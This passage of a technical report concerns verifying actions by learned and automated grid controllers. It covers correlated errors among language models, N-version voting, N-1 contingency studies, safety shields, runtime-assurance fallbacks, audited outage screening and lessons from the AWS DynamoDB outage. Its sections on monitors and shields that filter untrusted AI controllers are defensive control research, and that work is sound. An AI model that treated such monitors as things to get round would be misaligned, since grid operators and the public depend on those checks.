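Most of the recent measurements concern large language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers on two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, and the other with 349 models and about 12,000. On the 71-model leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. The overlap was greater for models from the same company or with the same architecture. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for company and architecture.

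A random-picking baseline understates how often models would choose the same wrong answer, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But a tempting wrong answer is also a shared difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's sense, and knowing that the question caused the overlap doesn't help an operator.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They studied 130 models, comparing those of similar ability from different developers with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. When models graded other models' answers, they gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, which is a reason to be careful about using one language model to approve another's work.

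Averages over pairs of models can understate how often a whole group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models got the same 17 problems wrong (5.2%), while a calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%.

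Models' errors overlap similarly on numerical predictions, which are more like an infrastructure forecast in megawatts than exam questions with four fixed answers are. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, the average errors of different models had correlations of 0.64 to 0.83, depending on the method. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a mean correlation of 0.77 among three language models that forecast the answers to 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

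The weather models in Garg and colleagues' comparison are closer to what a grid operator would use, and their correlations were lower, at 0.51 to 0.60. Models that predict the flow on one line might be more or less correlated. None of these studies tested models that control equipment. Eckhardt and Lee's argument applies to any kind of model, so it seems sensible to expect some overlap between two controllers, but we can't estimate its size from a leaderboard.

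### Does partial independence still help?

A second model usually makes an undetected mistake less likely, even when its errors are not independent of the first model's. In the storm example, it reduces the chance of an undetected mistake from 1.09% to 0.10%, an 11-fold improvement. If the two models' errors were independent, the improvement would be 92-fold.

AI-written programs can share mistakes, which reduces the benefit of using several. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents as the programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many had made the same geometrical mistake. Still,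 majority votes among three programs failed in 131 cases on average, compared with 387 for single programs.

Much of that average improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. Voting did little about the shared mistake. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, close to the 429 failures that marked the worst 5% of single programs. A second or third version seems to protect well against one bad model but much less against a misunderstanding that the versions share.

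Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much less voting helps when programs tend to fail together. They had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When the same model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

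Voting can also reduce accuracy if one model is clearly better than the rest. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model correctly answered 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was often wrong on those questions. An operator with one strong model and several weaker ones would do better to recheck the inputs when the models disagree than to follow the majority.

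Adding a second model also takes more money and time. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that writing N versions of a program costs about N times as much as writing one, although language models have made each version much cheaper. For a dispatcher, the bigger drawback may be that a system that acts only when both models agree misses more of the actions it should take.

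Two models can also become less independent over time, because engineers correct both after bad forecasts, often using the same past events. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how testing makes each version of a program more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. If engineers adjust the second model until it matches the first, it can no longer provide much independent confirmation.

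### Measuring the overlap from past cases

An operator doesn't have to guess how independent two models are. The simplest method is to run both on the same past cases and count how often they were wrong together. Nogueira and colleagues use this formula for the number we would expect if the failures were independent:

expected joint failures = (failures of A × failures of B) / number of cases

The operator first has to decide what counts as a failure. For our line, it could be a forecast on the wrong side of the 70 MW limit. Suppose there are 2,000 past cases, with these invented results:

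| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 1,902 | 38 | 1,940 |
| A wrong | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Total | 1,950 | 50 | 2,000 |

If the two models failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would be 60 × 50 / 2,000, or 1.5. They actually failed together 12 times, eight times as many. The most useful figure for the dispatcher is probably the share of A's mistakes that B would have exposed. B was right in 48 of the 60 cases in which A was wrong, or 80%, compared with an expected 97.5% under independence.

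Overall agreement is a poor guide. A and B were both right or both wrong in 95.7% of cases, which sounds like strong confirmation, but two independent models with the same accuracy would reach 94.65%. Goel and colleagues describe an existing measure, error consistency, that corrects for this:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The measure of shared failure is 0 for models that fail independently and 1 for models that always fail together. Here it is about 0.20. With three or more models, Chen's results suggest also counting the cases where all of them failed, because the pairwise figures may be too optimistic.

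The choice of cases matters as much as the formula:

- Neither model should have trained on the cases, because its errors on them would be unusually small.
- Ordinary and difficult conditions need separate counts. A figure for the whole year says little about how much B adds during a storm.
- Leaving out the cases in which the dispatcher intervened removes many of the difficult ones and may make the overlap look too small. Engineers can estimate the missing outcomes by adding back the calculated effect of the action, and then report the results with and without them.
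- A faulty meter in the historical record makes both models look wrong at once. Someone should check the joint failures by hand, which is feasible when there are only 12.

Small counts leave the joint failure rate uncertain. Twelve joint failures in 2,000 cases is a rate of 0.6%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 1.05%. Even if A and B had never failed together in those cases, the operator couldn't conclude that they were independent, because the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15%, twice what independence would predict.

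More cases would narrow the range, but nobody can collect enough for very rare failures. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the failure rates that life-critical systems require. An operator can reasonably use past cases to decide whether to wait for a second wind forecast. A claim that two models will almost never be wrong together about a dam needs other support, such as a physical limit on what the gates can do. The counts apply only to the two models that produced them, so the operator has to collect new ones after retraining either model.

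## How can the effect of an action be checked before it is taken?

Dispatchers usually check the predicted effect of an action, such as turning down a wind farm, by trying it first on a computer model of the grid. Two independent forecasts that the line will carry 78 MW at 2:20 are not a check on that prediction, because they don't cover what the action would do.

Curtailing the dispatcher's first choice of wind farm would have overloaded the neighbouring line. Suppose curtailing a second wind farm also takes half a megawatt off the threatened line for each megawatt cut, but barely affects the neighbouring line. A 20 MW cut there would bring the threatened line to 68 MW and leave the neighbouring line at 66 MW, both below the 70 MW limit. The dispatcher still has to check what would happen if a component then failed.

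### Losing one component at a time

To test for N-1 security, software removes one component from the model, calculates the new flows, compares them with the limits, puts the component back and moves on to the next. Engineers call each possible failure a contingency.

When a line fails, its power moves to other lines. A quick estimate for each of them is:

flow after the failure = flow before + factor × flow on the failed line

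Suppose 55% of the neighbour's power would move to our line if the neighbour failed. After the 20 MW cut, our line would then carry 68 + 0.55 × 66, or 104.3 MW. The cut fails the test if we take the French lines' immediate rating of 101 MW as the most our line may carry even briefly. To pass, the cut would have to bring our line down to 64.7 MW before the failure, which takes about 27 MW of curtailment instead of 20.

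The formula is a linear approximation. A full power-flow study takes longer but includes voltage effects that the formula leaves out. The software first guesses the voltage at every bus (a point where lines, generators or customers connect). It then calculates the flows those voltages would produce and adjusts the voltages until the power entering each bus equals the power leaving it.

Linear shortcuts can be very accurate in ordinary conditions. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (Shamseldein, 2026) compared one with full studies on a 140-bus model of the grid in northeastern North America. When generators shifted their output by 300 MW, the largest error on any line was 3.33 MW. But every line stayed in service in that comparison, and the shortcut can be badly wrong when a line fails on a heavily loaded grid.

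The full study's main drawback is the time it takes. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) reports about 12 milliseconds per contingency on a 300-bus test grid, so checking one action against the grid's roughly 268 credible line failures takes about three seconds. At that speed, our dispatcher could test 20 possible actions in a minute, but a controller that acts every two seconds, as RTE's NAZA can, couldn't finish testing one before it had to act.

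Grid operators already run these studies routinely. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) requires contingency analysis at least every 15 minutes. In North America, NERC's *TOP-001-3 R13 and IRO-008-2 R4 Real-Time Assessments* requires a similar assessment at least every 30 minutes. A controller's action still needs its own test, because an action taken between two routine studies changes the grid that the first one examined.

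Sometimes the software can't find a solution. Shamseldein simulated 20 line failures on the 140-bus model and got a solution for only one. A missing solution may mean that the grid would collapse, or only that the calculation failed. Shamseldein attributes the missing solutions to the solver and the test grid. In operation, it seems safer to count a missing solution as a failed check, since a program that looks only for reported overloads would allow the action.

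### A safety shield, step by step

A safety shield runs a test like this automatically on every action that a controller proposes. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, built one in April 2026 for a controller trained by reinforcement learning. It works as follows:

1. The controller proposes an action, such as disconnecting a line.
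2. The shield simulates the grid one time step ahead with that action in place.
3. It divides the predicted flow on each line by the line's limit. A line carrying 68 MW with a limit of 70 has a loading of 0.97.
4. If no loading is above 1, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the shield looks through a short list of alternatives and picks the safe one that changes the fewest controls compared with the proposal.

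The paper's appendix describes a different last step, in which the threshold is 0.98 and the shield replaces a rejected action with doing nothing. Doing nothing is a good substitute only if its forecast is acceptable. On our line, it leads to 78 MW and a loading of 1.11, which would fail the shield's test.

Malik tested the design in Grid2Op, a grid simulator, by forcing a line out of service on a small 14-bus grid. Each run lasted up to 200 time steps, and the results are averages over 20 runs.

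| Controller | Steps survived | Peak loading | Actions blocked per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller, no shield | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Learned controller with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level controller with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The ordinary learned controller survived three times as long with the shield, but overloads still occurred, with loading peaking at 1.14. The forced outage probably caused some overloads that none of the available actions could clear.

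In the two-level design, the learned part chooses only from a predefined set of simple changes to the grid's layout. This design performed best, but the shield intervened only about once every four runs. Malik gives no outage-test result for this controller without the shield, so we can't tell how much the shield contributed.

The evidence for shields is weaker on a larger grid with 59 lines. All the controllers, including those without a shield, survived the full 200 steps, so the evidence that shields prevent a collapse comes from the 14-bus grid. The learned controller without a shield had a peak loading of 0.88, almost the same as the complete system's 0.87. A shield did seem to help the two-level controller, whose peak was 0.98 without one.

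This shield also checks less than an N-1 study does, because it predicts the flows after the action but not after a further failure. It predicts only one step ahead, so it could approve an action that causes an overload several steps later. Malik suggests longer simulations as future work.

A shield can filter a controller's commands regardless of how the controller works. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (Papalia, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) points out that manufacturers may not want to reveal their control software, and that local grid operators can't analyse thousands of small devices one by one. An operator could use a shield to limit what any of these devices does. Similar filters have kept drones and vehicles from crashing when people gave them unsafe commands. The paper notes that nobody yet knows how much such filters would restrict the useful services that devices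 provide, such as helping to stabilise the grid's frequency.

### A quick calculation, then a reduced simulation

Frequency control leaves much less time for checks than relieving an overloaded line does. North American generators turn in step to produce alternating current at 60 hertz (Hz), and they slow down if demand exceeds supply. Shamseldein's July 2026 system uses a learned controller that adjusts 48 generators every tenth of a second. Fully simulating all of them would take too long, so each proposed adjustment goes through two faster tests.

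The first check uses algebra and takes about 2 milliseconds. The software multiplies each generator's change in output by linear factors to predict the flow on every line, then compares the flows with the lines' emergency ratings. It also checks voltages and limits how much a generator's output can change in one step.

If the proposal passes, a reduced simulation treats all 48 generators as one large machine and calculates its speed over the next second. This takes less than a millisecond. The software rejects the proposal if the frequency would fall below 59.4 Hz, the level at which the grid starts disconnecting customers, or change faster than 0.5 Hz per second. After any rejection, the grid's ordinary automatic control takes over for that step.

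The second test can't detect oscillations between regions, in which generators in one region speed up while those in another slow down, and power surges back and forth between them. These oscillations need at least two machines, and the model has only one. Shamseldein acknowledges this and plans to add more machines.

The gap matters because the ordinary controller helps with these oscillations. In a separate analysis, it raised the damping ratio, a measure of how quickly an oscillation dies away, from 0.0098 to 0.0222, while the learned controller left it unchanged. Shamseldein argues that this kind of analysis can't capture how the learned controller behaves, so the learned controller may do better in practice. But if one of its actions made an oscillation worse, neither test would block that action.

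The tests rejected about 1% of the learned controller's proposals in the conditions it was built for. Shamseldein then changed the grid's inertia, which is how strongly its spinning generators resist a change in speed. At the grid's original, higher inertia, the tests rejected 99.9% of the proposals. This was safe, but it left nearly all the control to the ordinary controller.

An operator can therefore treat a rise in rejections as a sign that conditions have moved away from the training data. The grid frequency did not show this in these experiments, because the simulation forces supply and demand to balance at every step, which keeps the frequency near 60 Hz whichever controller is used. For the same reason, the steady frequency is weak evidence that the two tests work.

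### Handing over to a trusted fallback

Shamseldein's return to ordinary control is an example of runtime assurance, in which an untrusted controller runs the system until a monitor detects a problem and a trusted fallback takes over. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (Slagel, White and colleagues, 2024) describes how NASA applies this to drones. The arrangement is safe only if the monitor detects the problem early enough for the fallback to correct it, and if the fallback itself can be trusted.

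How early the handover must happen depends on how fast the fallback works. Suppose one drone is following another and gaining on it at 10 metres per second. If the follower can brake at 2 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks by 25 metres before their speeds match. If the monitor checks the distance only once a second, the gap may shrink by another 10 metres before braking starts. The handover therefore has to happen while the gap is still at least 35 metres larger than the minimum safe distance.

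Slagel and colleagues used proof software to show that three drone systems of this kind stay safe even if nobody knows how the untrusted controller works. The proofs also put an upper limit on the time between the monitor's checks. The proofs rely on assumed limits to the drone's physical abilities, such as its top speed.

We can do the same calculation for our line. The flow is rising by 16 MW in 20 minutes, or 0.8 MW a minute, and a curtailment order takes 45 seconds to take effect. A monitor that relies on curtailment as its fallback therefore has to act before the flow reaches 69.4 MW. This works for a gradual rise, but if a neighbouring line failed, the flow could jump by 36 MW at once, and no monitor could react in time. Operators need the N-1 study to prepare for that.

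The fallback may be hard to prove safe, especially if it is old. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) removes the requirement to verify the fallback in advance and uses checks during operation instead.

Google's data centres provided an early example in daily use. In 2016 the company's AI lab, DeepMind, helped build a system that recommended cooling settings to operators. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a successor that by 2018 controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use, and dropped any action it had low confidence in. It then checked the best remaining action against limits the operators had set.

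The AI ran in the cloud, and the control system at each data centre checked every instruction again against its own limits before carrying it out. If the AI broke a limit, control passed to a neutral state. Operators could also switch to the older rule-based control at any time.

Gamble and Gao report average energy savings of about 30% after some months, even though Google restricted the AI to a narrow operating range. They don't report how often the local system rejected an instruction, so their account is better evidence that such a design was practical in 2018 than that the second check caught mistakes. Cooling also allows more time to correct a mistake than a power grid does, since a building usually takes minutes to warm up.

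### Language models that call physics solvers

A language model can write a plausible account of what an action would do without calculating anything. Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory in the US tried to prevent this with GridMind, an assistant for grid operators (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025). Its language model interprets a question, selects the calculation needed to answer it, and sends the request to conventional power-flow software. The model then explains the numbers the software returns. *Grid-Mind* (2026), a separate system, divides the work in a similar way when it assesses new connections to a grid.

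Jin and colleagues tested six language models on a 118-bus grid. All six reliably ran the calculation that finds the cheapest safe output for each generator. When asked for the five most critical lines in an N-1 study, five models gave the same list and a worst overload of 137%. The sixth, GPT-5 Mini, replaced one of those lines with another and reported an overload of 165%. Jin and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to differences between the models and suggest that GPT-5 Mini may have found stress that the others missed. A dispatcher who gets conflicting answers about the same grid has reason to check the solver's output directly.

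In a sample run, the solver reported success and found no overloads, but customers were using 4,242 MW while the generators were producing only 3,868 MW. No grid can run with a gap like that, so either the calculation or the reported totals were wrong. The language model helpfully flagged the gap of about 374 MW and suggested possible causes, but it still presented the case as solved, and the software's own quality check scored the result 7.2 out of 10.

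Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* quotes Kim as saying that trusted tools produce all the results and that the system verifies them before users see them. This design makes invented numbers less likely, but a number from a real solver can still be for the wrong grid, or for a different question from the one the operator asked. These tests used models from 2025, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes. A rule that blocks any result in which supply and demand don't match would help with every model.

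### Auditing the outages that nobody studied

If there is no time to study every contingency fully, operators can use the linear shortcut to decide which ones to study, which is called screening. The shortcut may rate a harmful outage as safe, and operators would then not study it further.

Audited Selective Verification, which Manoharan published in July 2026, adds a random check on the outages that the shortcut would skip. For each action that a controller proposes, the method goes through these steps:

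1. The software gives every possible line outage a danger score, using the linear shortcut.
2. It draws a random sample of the outages, ignoring their scores, and runs a full power-flow study on each. This is the audit.
3. It uses the audit results to find the highest score at which skipping still seems acceptable.
4. It runs full studies on all outages above that threshold and skips the rest, apart from those it has already audited.

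The operator chooses what "acceptable" means. In most of the experiments, at most 15% of the outages below the threshold may overload a line, and this limit must hold at least 90% of the time.

#### Why 15 clean cases are enough

Suppose 15% of the outages below the threshold are actually harmful. A randomly chosen one then has an 85% chance of being harmless, and the chance that n random choices are all harmless is about 0.85ⁿ. That chance is 10.3% for 14 choices and 8.7% for 15.

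So if more than 15% of the outages were harmful, 15 clean results in a row would happen less than 10% of the time. That meets the 90% confidence requirement. In general, the smallest number of clean cases is:

n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − violation limit), rounded up

A stricter limit requires a larger audit. The formula gives 45 clean cases for a limit of 5% and 230 for 1%. Finding a harmful outage also raises the number. With one such outage in the audit, the method needs at least 25 cases to certify the 15% limit.

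In the experiments, the software also picked the cheapest of eight possible audit sizes after seeing some results. Trying eight sizes creates eight chances of a lucky result, so Manoharan divides the permitted 10% chance of error by eight. This reduces it to 1.25% and raises the minimum number of clean cases from 15 to 27.

#### Choosing the threshold

The software tests thresholds in order, from the lowest score upwards, checking whether the audited outages below each one contain few enough errors to support the limit. It stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed. Searching all the thresholds for any that passed would again create many chances for one to pass by luck. The first group must contain enough audited outages, because a group that is too small can't pass even with no errors.

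The guarantee holds even if the danger score is inaccurate. If the score is poor, the audit finds harmful outages, the threshold drops, and the software runs more full studies. The guarantee also holds after a distribution shift, because each audit uses the grid as it would be after the proposed action, not past data. It does require the audit to be random and the full power-flow study to be correct.

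The 15% limit applies to all the outages below the threshold, including the audited ones. The limit for the unaudited outages alone is a little higher. If the audit covered a fifth of the group, it is 15% divided by 0.8, or 18.75%.

#### Results on a 1,354-bus grid

Manoharan compared the method with other kinds of screening on PEGASE, a public test grid with 1,354 buses, after the grid's operating conditions shifted.

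| Screening method | Unverified outages that broke a limit | Full studies needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear screening | 33.5% | 1% |
| Linear screening with a 10% safety margin | 33.6% | 1% |
| Threshold set from past data | 67.1% | Almost none |
| Full studies of the highest-scoring outages | 6.8% | 47% |
| Audited Selective Verification | 1.1% | 47% |

The safety margin made no difference because the shortcut's errors weren't small. In the most stressed conditions on this grid, the shortcut predicted no overload for 97% of the outages, although every one of them caused an overload. Setting the threshold from past data, a form of conformal prediction, did even worse because the past data no longer applied. Studying the highest-scoring outages worked fairly well, but only because Manoharan gave that method the same number of full studies as the audit required, which an operator without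 an audit wouldn't have known.

Manoharan also tested the guarantee over thousands of groups of about 1,000 outages. The guarantee allows up to 10% of the groups to break the 15% limit. On the 118-bus grid 5.8% of them did, and on the two larger grids none did.

One of the paper's tables puts the work needed on PEGASE at 0.23 of a complete set of full studies, while two others give 0.47 for the same settings. According to the text, the method saves between 29% and 75% of the work, and it saves the most on the 300-bus grid, where the figure is 0.25. Only 0.47 is consistent with this, so a saving of 53% is the safer figure to quote.

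A tighter limit reduces the savings:

| Test grid | Full studies at a 15% limit | At 5% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 buses | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| 300 buses | 25% | 37% | 100% |
| 1,354 buses | 47% | 53% | 76% |

At 100%, the grid has too few outages for the audit to certify anything, so the software studies them all.

#### What the guarantee leaves out

The method limits the share of skipped outages that are harmful, but it doesn't show that any particular one is harmless. PEGASE has about 1,750 credible line outages. If the software skips 53% of them, a violation rate of 1.1% leaves about ten harmful outages unstudied. The guarantee would allow about 170, while N-1 security allows none.

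An operator who insists on N-1 security can still use the method to reject an action if the audit finds one harmful outage, but would need the complete set of studies to approve it. Manoharan presents the method as a way to manage a risk budget and suggests always studying the outages with the worst consequences.

The guarantee also covers only thermal limits, meaning how much current a line can carry before it overheats. An action could pass the check and still leave part of the grid with dangerously low voltage. The full studies already calculate voltages, so adding voltage limits should be fairly easy, but Manoharan hasn't yet done so.

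Learned controllers are the main motivation for the work, but Manoharan didn't test one. The closest experiment used a conventional program that chose the cheapest generators and didn't account for N-1 security. On the 300-bus grid, this program raised the share of harmful outages from 30% to 61%. The audit kept violations among the unverified outages to 4.3%, but the software had to run 84% of the full studies. A learned controller that pushed the grid into equally unfamiliar conditions might require a similar share of full studies.

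### When the model of the plant is wrong

All these checks test an action against a model, which may not match the equipment. Suppose the control room's model shows a breaker as closed when it is open. In the model, each megawatt of curtailment takes 0.5 MW off our line, but the true figure is 0.3. The 27 MW cut should bring the line to 64.5 MW but actually brings it to 69.9 MW. That is within the 70 MW limit but leaves far too little room for the loss of the neighbouring line.

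If a model wrongly predicts that a cut is safe, a shield that uses the same model will allow it. A full N-1 study based on that model won't catch the error either, and neither will an audit, however many clean cases it includes. If the controller also used the model to choose the cut, one error in the model can make both the choice and the check wrong, which is a common-cause failure.

The experiments in this section can't show how often this would happen. Shamseldein used the same simulation software and grid model to train the controller, build the checks and measure the results. Malik's shield made its predictions with the same simulator that stood in for the grid. Manoharan used the full power-flow study to decide which outages counted as harmful, and the audit relied on the same study. These are reasonable ways to test an algorithm, but they don't account for differences between the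 simulator and a real grid. Malik notes that a real deployment would need a fast and reliable substitute for the simulator's perfect predictions.

A separately maintained model would be more likely to detect the open breaker, particularly if it takes breaker positions from another source. Simple limits on the action also help because they don't depend on a prediction. For example, a rule that no single order may curtail more than 30 MW limits the damage even if every simulation is wrong.

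The dispatcher can also test the model on the grid itself by sending part of the order first. A cut of 10 MW should lower the flow by 5 MW. If the meters show a drop of only 3 MW after allowing for the rising wind, the factor is closer to 0.3 and the full cut needs to be about 44 MW. Even with the 45-second delay, there is time for this first step before 2:20. The first cut has to be large enough to stand out from meter errors of about 1 MW, and small enough to be harmless if the model is wrong.

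## What must be checked again at the moment of action?

By 2:05 the dispatcher has a tested order to turn down the second wind farm by 27 MW. The simulation shows our line carrying 64.5 MW at 2:20, and 100.8 MW if the neighbouring line then fails, just under the immediate rating of 101 MW. But the simulation assumed the neighbouring line was carrying 66 MW. If it is carrying 68 MW when the order goes out, our line would carry 101.9 MW after the failure, and the order would no longer pass.

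The check was correct at 2:05 but went out of date because conditions changed. A check can also go out of date when another controller acts on the same equipment. A delay in sending the order leaves more time for either to happen.

### The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing to other companies. Late on 19 October 2025, customers in its Northern Virginia region lost access to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. The cause was conventional automation, not a learned model, but much like a grid controller, it assessed conditions, made a plan and carried it out without human approval.

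To reach DynamoDB, a computer looks up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns a numerical network address. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two kinds of program that keep these entries current. A Planner regularly writes a new plan for distributing traffic, and three independent Enactors, in separate locations, put the plans into effect. The failure happened in five steps:

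1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in place, which it was. It made this check only once, before it started.
2. It then fell far behind, because it had to retry its update on several DNS entries.
3. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans. A second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere and started a clean-up process, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
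4. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main entry and overwrote the newer plan with its old one.
5. The clean-up process deleted the old plan, which was now in use. The entry was left with no network addresses.

Normally the next plan would have repaired the entry. But Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team explained in a talk, transcribed in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, that each update also saved a pointer to the plan it was replacing, so that staff could quickly go back to it. With that plan deleted, the code had nothing to point to, and every later update failed. Engineers had to repair the entry by hand, and many of their tools needed a working Enactor.

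| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | DynamoDB's addresses disappear |
| 12:38 am | Engineers identify the DNS entry as the cause |
| 1:15 am | Temporary fixes reconnect some internal services |
| 2:25 am | Engineers finish restoring the entries, and customers reconnect by 2:40 |
| 5:28 am | New virtual servers begin to start again, with delays |
| 9:36 am | Engineers switch off an automatic failover that is removing healthy capacity |
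| 1:50 pm | Virtual servers start normally |
| 2:20 pm | The main disruption ends |

DynamoDB was unreachable for less than three hours, but the wider disruption lasted more than 14. AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide while it fixed the fault. According to Kazuya's transcript, engineers had validated the fix by 22 October and had the automation running everywhere by 28 October. AWS also promised to add protection against incorrect plans, add new tests of how its virtual-server service recovers, and limit how fast its load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, can remove capacity.

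After the outage, Howard's team built a formal model, a mathematical description of the states the system can reach, and found that later changes had introduced the fault into the original design. A proof of that design would therefore have gone out of date too. Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) points out that the spare Enactors, their locks, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the rollback pointer were all meant to make the system more reliable. Each seems sensible alone, so engineers who add a defence also need to test how it works with the others.

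### What each defence prevents

The last column of this table is a judgement based on AWS's account and Howard's talk. Nobody has tested it.

| Defence | What it prevents | Likely effect in the AWS case |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry time | Use of an old prediction or approval | Blocks the old plan, if it expires soon enough |
| Recheck at execution | Action on conditions that have changed | Blocks the old plan |
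| Select-before-operate | Operation of the wrong device, or by two controllers at once | Little, because the delayed Enactor could select again |
| Lock | Simultaneous changes to the same thing | AWS had locks, but they covered one entry at a time |
| Limit on speed and size | A large change before anyone can respond | Keeps some addresses, if the limit forbids removing them all |
| Small steps | Full exposure to a mistake | Confines the loss to some customers |
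| Automatic reversal | A lasting bad result | Depends on a rollback that still works |

### Expiry times and rechecking

A curtailment order that leaves after 2:19:15 takes effect too late, so the dispatcher's approval should expire by then. The approval should also have conditions, because a breaker could open ten seconds after it is given. For example, the dispatcher could approve the 27 MW cut until 2:12, provided that no nearby breaker has changed position and the neighbouring line carries no more than 66.3 MW. Software can check those conditions almost instantly before it sends the order. If one fails, the software can run the full simulation again.

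When many approvals or leases expire together, renewing them can overload a system. The AWS service that starts virtual servers holds a lease on each physical machine and renews it every few minutes. Many leases ran out during the DynamoDB outage. When the database came back, the service had so many to renew that its attempts timed out before finishing, and it queued them again. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart some of the service's computers. A control room whose approvals all expired during a communications failure could face a similar backlog.

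Conditions can change even between a last-moment check and the action, so the dispatcher needs a margin for the 45-second delay. In software, engineers can prevent this by combining the check and the change in one transaction, which either succeeds or changes nothing. AWS's Enactors already used such a transaction to confirm that they held the lock. If it had also checked that the plan was still newer than the one in place, it would have rejected the old plan.

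The clean-up process needed a recheck too. It judged plans by their age, when the important question was whether anything was using them.

### Select-before-operate and locks

In many control systems, the control centre must send one command to select a breaker and then a second to operate it. This is called select-before-operate. Schneider Electric's *Controls with Enhanced Security* describes a version in which a selected device refuses requests from every client except the one that selected it.

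The selection also expires if the operate command doesn't follow in time. According to the relay manual *G60 Generator Protection System*, engineers can set this limit between 2 and 60 seconds, and the default is 30. After the operate command, the relay allows a tenth of a second by default for the breaker to reach the commanded position, and ends the command if it doesn't.

These rules make it harder to operate the wrong breaker, or for two controllers to operate the same one at once. They don't test whether the breaker should open. A controller with a 20-minute-old order can select the breaker and operate it a second later, well within the time limit.

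Select-before-operate is also optional in many systems. The relay defaults to direct control, which skips the selection. DNP3, a communications protocol that electricity and water companies use, supports both methods, according to DNP Users Group's *A DNP3 Protocol Primer* (2005). AVEVA's *SELECT and OPERATE* (2021) notes that a DNP3 field unit can handle only one select-and-operate sequence at a time, which could slow an action involving several breakers.

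Locks apply the same idea to things other than a single device. Each of AWS's locks recorded which Enactor held it and when it would expire, so a crashed Enactor couldn't block the others forever. The locks prevented two Enactors from changing an entry at once, but they also contributed to the delay. One Enactor failed to get a lock several times in a row and waited after each attempt, which made its age check out of date because the Planner kept producing new plans.

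A lock covering the whole job, including the clean-up, might have prevented the failure. Howard's team had decided against locks that spanned several entries because they would have made the system more complex.

### Limits, small steps and reversal

If a rule only limits each order to 30 MW of curtailment, a controller that acts every two seconds could curtail 150 MW in ten seconds. The rule therefore also needs a limit on total curtailment over time, such as no more than 60 MW in any ten minutes.

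AWS had a problem like this with its load balancers during the recovery. New servers came into service before their network settings had arrived, so automatic health checks failed even on working equipment. The software removed equipment from DNS, then put it back when the next check succeeded. These repeated changes overloaded the health-check system, which triggered a failover that took still more capacity out of service. In response, AWS promised to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove in such a failover, which it calls velocity control.

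Some emergencies require a large, fast change. Howard suggested separate lanes for urgent and routine updates. Most of DynamoDB's new plans were for routine changes that could have taken hours, and with fewer plans the fault would never have been exposed. However, a rarely used emergency lane may not work when staff need it.

Acting in steps takes longer but gives more chances to recheck. Suppose the dispatcher splits the 27 MW cut into three orders of 9 MW and waits a minute after each for it to take effect and for someone to read the meters. The first order then has to go out by 2:17:15, two minutes earlier than a single order would. The dispatcher can stop after 9 MW if the neighbouring line responds badly.

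Software can also reverse an action automatically when the result differs too much from the prediction. Reversal can be very fast. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) describes a test of a protection device that reverses any command it classifies as false and only then queries the control centre. It issued the reversal after 46 milliseconds on average. When the command was genuine, the device reinstated it 175 milliseconds after the original. These times cover only issuing the commands, not moving any equipment.

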